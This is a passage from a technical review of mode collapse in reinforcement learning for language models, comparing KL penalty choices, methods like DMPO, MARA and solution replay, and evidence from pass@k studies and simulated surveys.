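Changing the penalty therefore changes the target, which is what a perfect model would match, while changing how divergence from the target is measured affects which errors an imperfect model makes. Wang and colleagues proposed replacing reverse KL in the penalty, which changes the target, but their mode-seeking argument is about imperfect fits. Developers may not always know which penalty they are using. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GX-Chen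 and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO may have estimated a forward KL by accident when its designers meant to use the reverse.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) describes collapse on its project page as "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution". That explains collapse where rewards differ, or where the reference model was already more likely to give one answer than others. It doesn't explain what happens when a model falls short of its target, which two other papers address.

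### When the model can't match its target

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The target multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, relative to the wrong answers. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. If the base model is right 10 per cent of the time, the target is right 90 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.23$ and more than 99.9 per cent at $\beta=0.1$.

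For a model that can match its target, then, a weak penalty does not reduce the variety of correct answers. But with no penalty ($\beta=0$), every distribution that is always correct scores equally under the objective, whether it is the filtered model or a single correct answer repeated every time.

Dymetman argues that real models often can't match the filtered model. To copy it exactly, a model that writes one token at a time would have to adjust each token's probability by the chance that the base model would reach a correct answer from there. On a hard problem, working out that chance early in the answer could be as difficult as solving the problem. Memorising one correct answer is far easier, since the model only has to make one token likely at each step. If the penalty is weak, small gains in correctness outweigh large losses of variety, so a model that can't be both correct and varied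 loses variety.

To illustrate this, Dymetman built a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The base model is correct about 35 per cent of the time. The trained model has a handicap, in that it chooses the third token by looking only at the second, so it can't check what the first one was. Here is what training produced, with entropy converted to an effective number of sequences:

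| β | Effective number of sequences | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an effective number of about 7.4. Reverse KL does contribute to collapse in this setting, because the handicapped model stays much more varied when it minimises forward KL from the filtered model instead. However, it is then correct only about 39 per cent of the time, hardly better than the base model. Covering all nine correct sequences forces it to produce many wrong ones, much as the racing policy steers between two safe routes.

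The handicap explains only part of the collapse, because the model that ended up repeating 000 had not found the best solution available to it. An always-correct model of this kind can produce up to three of the nine correct sequences, for example 000, 111 and 222 by copying the previous token each time. If it keeps the base model's proportions among the sequences it retains, its KL penalty depends only on their total probability under the base model, and the penalty is smaller when that total is larger. A model that keeps all three sequences therefore has the same reward as one that keeps only 000 but a smaller penalty, so it scores better on the objective at every $\beta$ above zero.

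Dymetman also reports collapse in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, when training started from the base model with a small $\beta$. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. The target was the same in both cases and the model could match it, so the difference must come from the path that training took. Dymetman calls the link between a limited model and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a proven result, and these experiments are too small to show how much the link matters in large language models.

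### Collapse along the way

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the path itself. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, and they follow its probabilities as training raises the average reward in very small steps. An outcome's advantage, $a_i$, is its reward minus the model's current average reward. They show that the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

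$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by that outcome's probability. If two outcomes are equally good but the model produces one more often, that one gets more reinforcement and the gap between them widens. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximises average reward, even with perfect exploration.

A small example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30 per cent of the time, correct answer B 20 per cent of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong answer earns 0, so A and B both start with an advantage of 0.5. A's lead over B grows as the errors disappear:

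| Share of wrong answers | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 13 to 1 |

So the mechanism is real, and it changes the odds between answers with equal rewards, where the target theory predicts no change. But it is slower than the exponential growth in the odds that Sinha and colleagues describe, which would require the advantages to stay roughly constant. In the example, the advantages shrink towards zero because the average reward approaches 1 as the model stops making mistakes. Each tenfold reduction in errors takes about ten times as long as the one before. If every answer were correct from the start, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change.

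When a model can match its target, a KL penalty does more than oppose the collapse, which is all Sinha and colleagues say it does. The penalty gives the objective a single best solution, which in the example keeps A and B at the reference model's odds of 1.5 to 1. With enough training, the penalty would undo the drift. With a small $\beta$, this correction can be so slow that training ends long before it finishes, which would fit Dymetman's model that collapsed although it could have matched its target. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, many recipes for training reasoning models now have no KL term, so they have no penalty to undo the drift.

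An outcome can gain the initial lead because there are more ways to reach it. In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a policy moved through a grid towards either of two goals with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the policy reached both goals early on but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. Choosing evenly among all 42 paths would have taken it there 83 per cent of the time, so the number of paths explains a preference for that goal but not the near-total loss of the other. In a language model, an answer that can be worded in many ways may have a similar head start.

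GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment is the clearest sign that both accounts are needed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 at random. The reward was 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model had preferred.

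With equal rewards, the target preserves the base model's preference, which explains why training didn't make the two numbers equally likely. It doesn't explain why the less likely number disappeared, unless the base model almost never chose it. It also can't explain any run that settled on 2, because that would reverse the base model's preference. A small lead that grows during training could explain both results, if chance put 2 ahead early in some runs.

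## Do mode-covering objectives prevent collapse?

Mode-covering objectives sometimes prevent collapse, but not reliably. Several methods modelled on forward KL have improved results on tasks with many good answers, while in other experiments reverse KL did as well or better. In the most informative comparison, the mode-covering loss stayed the same and only the target changed. The model trained on the more even target ended up with more distinct solutions.

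### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of answers that GRPO samples, eight in these experiments, DMPO builds a target distribution. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the share

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 1/15. The reference model doesn't appear in this formula, so two equally good answers get equal shares even if one is much rarer.

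The loss compares these shares with the model's own preferences among the eight answers. If $\phi_i$ is the average log probability per token of answer $i$, the model's share for it is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}$$

DMPO measures mismatch by the average squared difference between $p_i$ and $q_i$. It doesn't use the obvious measure, forward KL from $p$ to $q$, because the gradient of forward KL can become very large when a share is close to zero.

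This loss covers modes only among the eight answers that the model itself writes, so a good answer that the model never writes has no effect. If the model has collapsed completely and writes the same answer eight times, each copy has a share of one eighth in both distributions and the loss is zero.

Another problem with averaging over tokens is that a model that matched the target perfectly would be extremely narrow where rewards differ. Suppose two answers of 100 tokens each have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The target makes the better one about 4.5 times as likely. But $q$ is based on per-token probabilities, so to match that ratio, the model would have to make the better answer 4.5 times as likely at a typical token, and so about $10^{65}$ times as likely overall. The loss does even out answers with equal rewards, if they are about equally long.

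The paper tests DMPO mainly on problems where a valid solution is much easier to find than the best one, such as planning a short route through many cities. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional algorithm and is zero for invalid solutions.

| Starting model | Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Quality ratio, problems shown as images | 38.4% | 43.1% |
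| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Quality ratio, problems in text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy, six mathematics benchmarks | 42.5% | 44.5% |

The paper infers greater variety from these gains in quality. Its best evidence comes from drawing more samples per problem. With sixteen samples, GRPO and DMPO found valid solutions almost equally often (96.0 and 97.9 per cent), but DMPO had the higher quality ratio (58.3, against 51.9 for GRPO). Extra samples would not help a model that always gave the same answer, so DMPO's larger gain in quality suggests a wider range of good solutions. GRPO's success rate also rose, from 54.7 per cent with one sample to 96.0 with sixteen, so that model had not collapsed completely either.

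Other results make mode covering a doubtful explanation. The DMPO model had lower entropy than the GRPO model, which the paper interprets as confidence in its reasoning steps. On the image problems, the matching loss without GRPO scored 38.5 per cent, about the same as GRPO alone. FlowRL, an earlier method that fits a reward-based target with reverse KL, scored 38.9 per cent. Only the combination of GRPO and the matching loss did clearly better.

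### Changing the penalty

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) keeps the reward in RLVR but replaces the reverse-KL penalty with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Wang and colleagues had tried alternatives to reverse KL in DPO in 2023. The new penalty uses answers sampled from the starting model, so training keeps rehearsing what that model could already do. The paper reports better results on mathematics and database queries, both with one attempt per problem and with many. Huang and colleagues cite it as evidence that these divergences preserve more diversity.

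Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, got a less favourable result for forward KL. They were mainly interested in how a penalty assigns blame to tokens. In GRPO, each token usually pays only for its own departure from the reference model, although it also influences every token after it. Their method adds the later departures to each token's penalty. They then compared the two directions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The scores are pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct, in per cent:

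| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO without penalty | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.7 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| AIME24 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 22.3 | 32.2 |
| AIME25 | 7.2 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| AMC23 | 52.8 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.8 | 57.2 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| MinervaMath | 36.0 | 48.6 | 46.4 | 48.0 |

Reverse KL did better than forward KL on five of the six benchmarks, and forward KL did worse than no penalty on four. This counts against the view that mode covering helps, because useful variety should raise the chance that at least one of sixteen answers is right. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the model's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

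The ranking was not very stable, though. In a variant that subtracted an average penalty from each token, reverse KL's mean lead shrank from 4.6 percentage points to 1.5. Forward KL scored higher on MATH500 in that variant, and reverse KL on AIME25. The published error margins come from resampling answers, so they don't measure how much results might differ in a second training run.

### Can a forward-KL penalty still leave one strategy?

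Huang and colleagues prove that it can. Their theorem treats a strategy as a group of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. Under a forward-KL penalty, the target for each strategy is $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\Lambda-r)$, as in the formula for single answers, where $\Lambda$ is above the highest reward. If the best strategy leads every other by at least $\Delta$, then $\Lambda-r$ is at least $\Delta$ for all the others. Together they can have no more than

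$$\frac{\beta\,(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{best}))}{\Delta}$$

of the probability. As the lead grows relative to $\beta$, this limit approaches zero.

The three penalties differ a great deal in how large the lead must be. Suppose there are two strategies that the reference model finds equally likely. These are the leads at which the target gives the better one 99 per cent of the probability, worked out from the equations in the proof:

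| Penalty | Lead required | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.8β | 0.018 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6β | 0.046 |
| Forward KL | 49.5β | 0.495 |

Forward KL is about ten times as resistant to concentration as reverse KL here, but it doesn't rule it out. The JS figure understates its resistance, because the JS divergence is only about a quarter of either KL for small departures from the reference model. If the JS penalty had four times the weight to compensate, the required lead would be about 7β.

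The theorem excludes ties, but Huang and colleagues argue that strategies rarely tie, even when every correct answer earns the same reward. For example, one strategy might lead to a correct answer 80 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, so their average rewards would differ by 0.5.

Their case against forward KL is mathematical, but they did train language models with a JS penalty. The results below show Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over four attempts on two sets of competition problems. Mesh Learning is their own method, and the coach gives it solution methods to try.

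| Training | AIME26 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| GRPO with JS penalty | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| GRPO with coach | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The JS penalty helped on one set and hurt on the other. On AIME26, accuracy eventually dropped sharply under every ordinary recipe tested, including those with a KL or JS penalty.

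Mesh Learning itself uses a mode-covering loss. Before training, another language model acts as the coach and proposes four methods for each problem, without working out the solution. The model being trained then attempts the problem with each method. Let $z_i$ be the average log probability of its correct solutions by method $i$, and $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ the same average under the starting model. The added loss is

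$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\text{even spread}\;\|\;\mathrm{softmax}(z-z^{\text{ref}})\right)$$

where softmax converts the four differences into shares that add up to one. This is a forward KL, so it penalises the model heavily if one method falls far behind the others. It is zero when all four have gained equally since the start of training. The even spread therefore applies to growth, and a method that began as a rarity may remain one. Since the coach's suggestions made no difference to GRPO on these two tests, the balancing loss appears to be essential to the gain.

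### Raising the reward of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the target itself becomes even. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works as follows:

1. Decide which answers count as good, for instance by checking whether they are correct.
2. Choose a good answer that has a high probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, $z$.
3. For every other good answer $y$, replace the reward with

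$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

4. Leave the rewards of all other answers unchanged and train as usual.

The rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the larger its new reward. The usual target multiplies the reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With the new reward, that product is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

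The right-hand side doesn't depend on $y$, so every good answer has the same probability in the target. If two correct answers each have a reward of 1, but one is nine times as likely as the other under the reference model, then at $\beta=0.1$ the rarer answer's reward rises to about 1.22, and the two become equally likely in the target. If a prompt has no good answers, the rewards don't change and the target stays close to the reference model.

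GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without automatic checks, and on a model that designs molecules. They report greater diversity with no loss of quality. Both directions of the penalty failed without MARA but worked with it. A mode-seeking objective can therefore produce varied answers if its target is varied.

The formula also suggests a limit, because it spreads probability evenly over texts rather than over ideas. If one proof has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first proof gets 99 per cent of the probability.

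The increase can also be large for long answers. Suppose a correct 300-token answer has a log probability 0.5 lower per token than the anchor's. At $\beta=0.01$, its reward rises by 1.5, which is more than the usual reward for being correct. A wrong answer that passed the checker would get the same increase, so unusual mistakes could earn especially high rewards.

### Practising every solution equally

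d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, approach the problem by storing solutions. They built a benchmark, ModeBench, whose automatic checker reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. The tasks are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra and planning with a limited set of ingredients. The researchers measure variety as the chance that two correct answers to a problem are different solutions, which is one minus the collision probability among correct answers.

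RLVR reduced this variety in 14 of 15 comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B. Seven recent large models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also showed little variety. Each had an effective number of solutions below 1.5, although some problems had as many as 355 solutions.

The remedy is to keep a separate store of solutions for each training problem. The first time a new correct solution appears, a program saves one example of it, up to 16 per problem. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, the model trains on the stored examples with the loss

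$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\frac{\ln q(e_c)}{|e_c|}$$

where $e_c$ is one of the $n$ stored examples, $|e_c|$ is its length in tokens and $q(e_c)$ is its probability under the model. This is supervised fine-tuning with equal weight on each solution, apart from the adjustment for length. It is therefore a mode-covering loss whose target is an even spread over the solutions found so far. A solution that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times.

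On Qwen2.5-0.5B, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared this with a KL penalty that ties the model to its starting point. Both methods built on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The results for a strong penalty, $\beta=0.3$, differed enormously between tasks:

| Task | Training | Variety | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with ingredients | KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Planning with ingredients | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
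| Algebra | KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Algebra | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On the planning task, the starting model already had a variety of 0.91, so a strong penalty for moving away from it preserved a wide range of solutions. On algebra, the same penalty also preserved the starting model's bad answers, so the trained model could not solve most problems. Replay raised accuracy on algebra but left almost no variety in the correct solutions.

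A further experiment varied the target while keeping the same mode-covering loss. It compared replay with equal weights to replay with weights proportional to how often the model had found each solution. Over eight attempts at a problem, equal weights produced on average 0.32 more solutions beyond the first than proportional weights did. Pass@8 differed by 0.01, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.14. A mode-covering loss therefore isn't enough to prevent collapse if the target is uneven.

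The researchers also ran a few tests on Qwen2.5-7B, with one pair of training runs per task. These use MaxRL, another reinforcement-learning objective, with and without replay:

| Task | Pass@8, MaxRL | Pass@8, with replay | Variety, MaxRL | Variety, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 0.396 | 0.818 | 0.055 | 0.353 |
| Algebra | 0.000 | 0.744 | undefined | 0.017 |
| Planning with ingredients | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.384 | 0.348 |

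Replay improved both measures on graph colouring. On algebra it prevented a complete loss of accuracy but again kept hardly any variety, and on planning it made little difference. Replay also can't store a solution that the model never finds during training.

### When mode seeking protects earlier abilities

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which has a mode-covering objective, with reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and matched or beat fine-tuning on the new task.

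To explain this, the paper treats a language model as a mixture of two distributions, one for earlier knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and can shift the new-task distribution towards better ones while leaving the other distribution largely alone. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains on answers from elsewhere, some of which the model may give very low probability. Forward KL penalises this heavily, and raising the probability of those answers can take probability away from earlier knowledge.

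Further experiments in the paper indicate that the benefit comes from training on the model's own answers, rather than from the KL penalty. This helps reconcile the result with *The Choice of Divergence*, which uses a mode-covering penalty to prevent forgetting. That penalty relies on answers from the starting model, so it doesn't force the model being trained to cover unfamiliar text. Neither result means that a model that keeps an ability also keeps the variety in its answers. For example, a model could still solve all the old arithmetic problems but use the same method every time.

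## What does collapse cost when many answers are drawn?

Drawing many answers from a model helps only if the answers differ. When a program can check each answer, collapse can waste most of the attempts. Researchers have measured this loss in mathematics and programming. Collapse can also leave too few useful examples for reinforcement learning and make simulated survey respondents too alike. In those two cases, the evidence that the outputs are too similar is stronger than the evidence that the similarity does harm.

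### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ at each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a whole test is the average over its problems. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw a larger number of answers, $n$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then calculate the chance that $k$ answers picked from those $n$ include a correct one:

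$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

On a test with two problems, a collapsed model might always solve the first and never the second, while a varied model might solve each 30 per cent of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Collapsed model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 76% |
| 16 | 50% | 99.7% |

The collapsed model is better if you can use only one answer, but the varied model is better if you get two or more attempts and can recognise a correct answer, for example by running tests on a computer program.

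Pass@k ignores variety among correct answers, so a model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100 per cent. Such a model is less useful to people who want several solutions to choose from. D'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to colour 128 graphs, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but eight attempts at a graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even with 512 attempts per problem, the number of different solutions levelled off far below the number known to exist. Pooling answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model alone.

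### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with RLVR-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. They found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images, where they compared each trained model with the instruction-tuned model it had started from.

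They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A breakdown by problem on Minerva shows how the two columns can move in opposite directions. After RLVR, there were more problems that a 7B model solved nearly every time, but also more that it never solved. This moved it towards the collapsed model in the two-problem example. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

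Yue and colleagues' claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large $k$ is stronger than their figures support. When they compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, three slightly beat the base model's 69.1 per cent at $k=256$. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six beat the base model's 96.2 per cent. GRPO fell below the base model there only with longer training, scoring 97.2 per cent after 150 steps and 95.4 per cent after 450.

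Lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its scores at large $k$ improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 substantially.

### Do lucky guesses explain the result?

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who picked numbers at random 1,024 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once, and a language model can probably guess better than that.

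In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another language model judged each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version, as Yue and colleagues would expect. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to $k=1{,}024$. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

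This is good evidence that guessing inflates the base model's AIME scores at large $k$, although it comes from one trained model and a fallible judge. But guessing can't explain everything, because base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues also read solutions to some of the hardest problems that each model had solved. On school mathematics, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME24, they found one for 5 of the base model's 6 problems and 4 of the trained model's 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. The samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes weren't all luck.

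Pass@k is hard to interpret when $k$ is very large. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as $k$ grows without limit, pass@k becomes the share of problems that the model has a nonzero chance of solving. Language models give every token some probability, so in theory nearly any model would eventually score 100 per cent. The paper proposes instead reporting how many problems a model solves at each level of reliability.

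### Can training reach new problems?

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight answers per problem in each pass. Some of the unsolved problems became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable.

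When training continued from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the same problems, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent on average, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues argue that most of the training used the wrong problems. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the model is practically certain to solve the problem in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the model. (One success in eight is weak evidence, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 per cent will produce one about 8 per cent of the time.) When they trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks tested. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that a model with only a few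 samples to learn from can stop solving a problem it could solve before, because training can commit it to a wrong answer that it had previously given only some of the time.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that models first concentrate on solutions they already favour, but with longer training may start to explore and so solve a wider range of problems. This is hard to reconcile with the decline that Chen and colleagues measured, unless the effect of longer training depends on whether it includes new problems.

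The starting model and the task also seem to matter:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The paper suggests that RLVR merely sharpens a model when supervised fine-tuning has already shown it solutions to the same questions. That can't fully explain the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no supervised fine-tuning between pre-training and RLVR.
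- *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model that works with images to find its way through mazes. The base model solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model succeeded about 10 per cent of the time on mazes with two turns.
- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools. On one category of task, the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3 per cent against 33.5, but the model trained with reinforcement learning led by about 4 points at $k=64$.

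The largest reported gain is in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared ordinary RLVR with a method that adds a few worked solutions from a teacher model for problems at the edge of the student model's ability. Across five starting models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. Only about 20 problems per round came with teacher solutions, but the gain still can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

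These experiments show that RLVR can make new problems solvable, but that common RLVR recipes for mathematics can lose more solvable problems than they gain.

### When a whole group earns the same reward

Collapse can also hinder the training that causes it. GRPO gives each of the $G$ answers in a group an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or suppresses it:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

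Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the answers are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the chance that a group contains both correct and wrong answers is

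$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, the varied model from the two-problem example would produce a useful group 94 per cent of the time. The collapsed model would never produce one, because it is always right on one problem and always wrong on the other. The collapsed model scores higher with a single attempt, but GRPO can't improve it on either problem.

Cai and colleagues note that a model most needs to learn the problems where every answer fails. Collapse can cause these failures, because a model that keeps repeating one wrong approach has little chance of finding a better one. But a varied model may also fail eight times at a hard problem.

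d'Aliberti and colleagues checked every group during training and found that replaying stored solutions increased the share of groups with a useful signal. This supports the link between variety and learning. It doesn't tell us how much accuracy collapse costs, because replay also trains the model directly on correct solutions.

Some algorithms can learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. Chen and colleagues' method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so training still makes those answers less likely, but it doesn't show the model a correct solution.

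One advantage of subtracting the average is that GRPO stops narrowing the model once all its answers are correct. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler algorithm without this step. In a route-finding task, variety kept falling even after the model reached perfect accuracy on its training problems, because training continued to reinforce every correct route the model sampled. A KL penalty preserved some variety but sometimes lowered accuracy. The main experiments used a single-layer model, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in practice.

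### Simulated survey respondents

When language models stand in for survey respondents, the averages can be right even if the individual answers are badly wrong. Suppose a survey asks people to rate a policy from 1 to 5, and half the respondents live in cities:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| City residents | 75% answer 1, 25% answer 5 | All answer 2 |
| Rural residents | 25% answer 1, 75% answer 5 | All answer 4 |
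| Overall average | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 |
| Share of variance explained by residence | 25% | 100% |

The model gets the overall average and both group averages right. But everyone in the real population has a strong opinion, and none of the simulated people do. The simulation also makes opinion look entirely determined by where people live. Drawing another 10,000 simulated respondents wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same two answers.

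Skobelev and colleagues cite two studies of real surveys that found this kind of loss. In the first, by Bisbee and colleagues in 2024, synthetic surveys could match overall statistics but failed to capture the variation between individuals or reproduce the relationships between variables that researchers estimate by regression. Newer models still have this problem. In the second study, a 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, 15 language models showed the same compression across seven surveys.

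Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on 1,000 survey records, and its answers became more realistic in aggregate on surveys it hadn't trained on. That alone doesn't show the problem is solved, because a simulation can match the totals and still miss the variation between people. Skobelev and colleagues brought the spread of answers close to the human level, but for questions the models had seen in training.

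These studies measured the missing variation but not whether it leads to bad decisions, though it plausibly could. A government that relied on the simulation above might conclude that nobody would object strongly to the policy. A researcher who used it to plan a real survey would recruit too few people, because estimating an average takes more people when answers vary more.

### Synthetic training data

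Developers also sample many answers to make training data for other models, and a collapsed model can fill a large dataset with near-copies. When d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 512 attempts per problem, it found between one and four different solutions to Python problems that had several hundred on average. They didn't train another model on those answers, so the harm to a model trained on them is an inference.

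Olmo 3's Think model lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning on other models' output. There was no matching run on human-written solutions, so we can't tell how much of that loss came from the machine-written data.

Synthetic data can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, and found that its pass@k was well above the base model's at every $k$ they tested. A good teacher can therefore add abilities even if its solutions are less varied than human ones. The risk of losing variety grows when each new model trains on the previous model's output, which can lead to model collapse.

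## Do collapsed models make people's writing and opinions more alike?

Collapsed models can make people's writing more alike. In several experiments, people who took ideas or sentences from a chatbot wrote pieces that were more similar to each other than those of people writing alone, although readers often rated the assisted pieces more highly. The size of the effect depends on what the chatbot supplies and how much of it people use. The effect on opinions is harder to judge, because a chatbot can shift the views people express without making those views more alike.

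### Three separate claims

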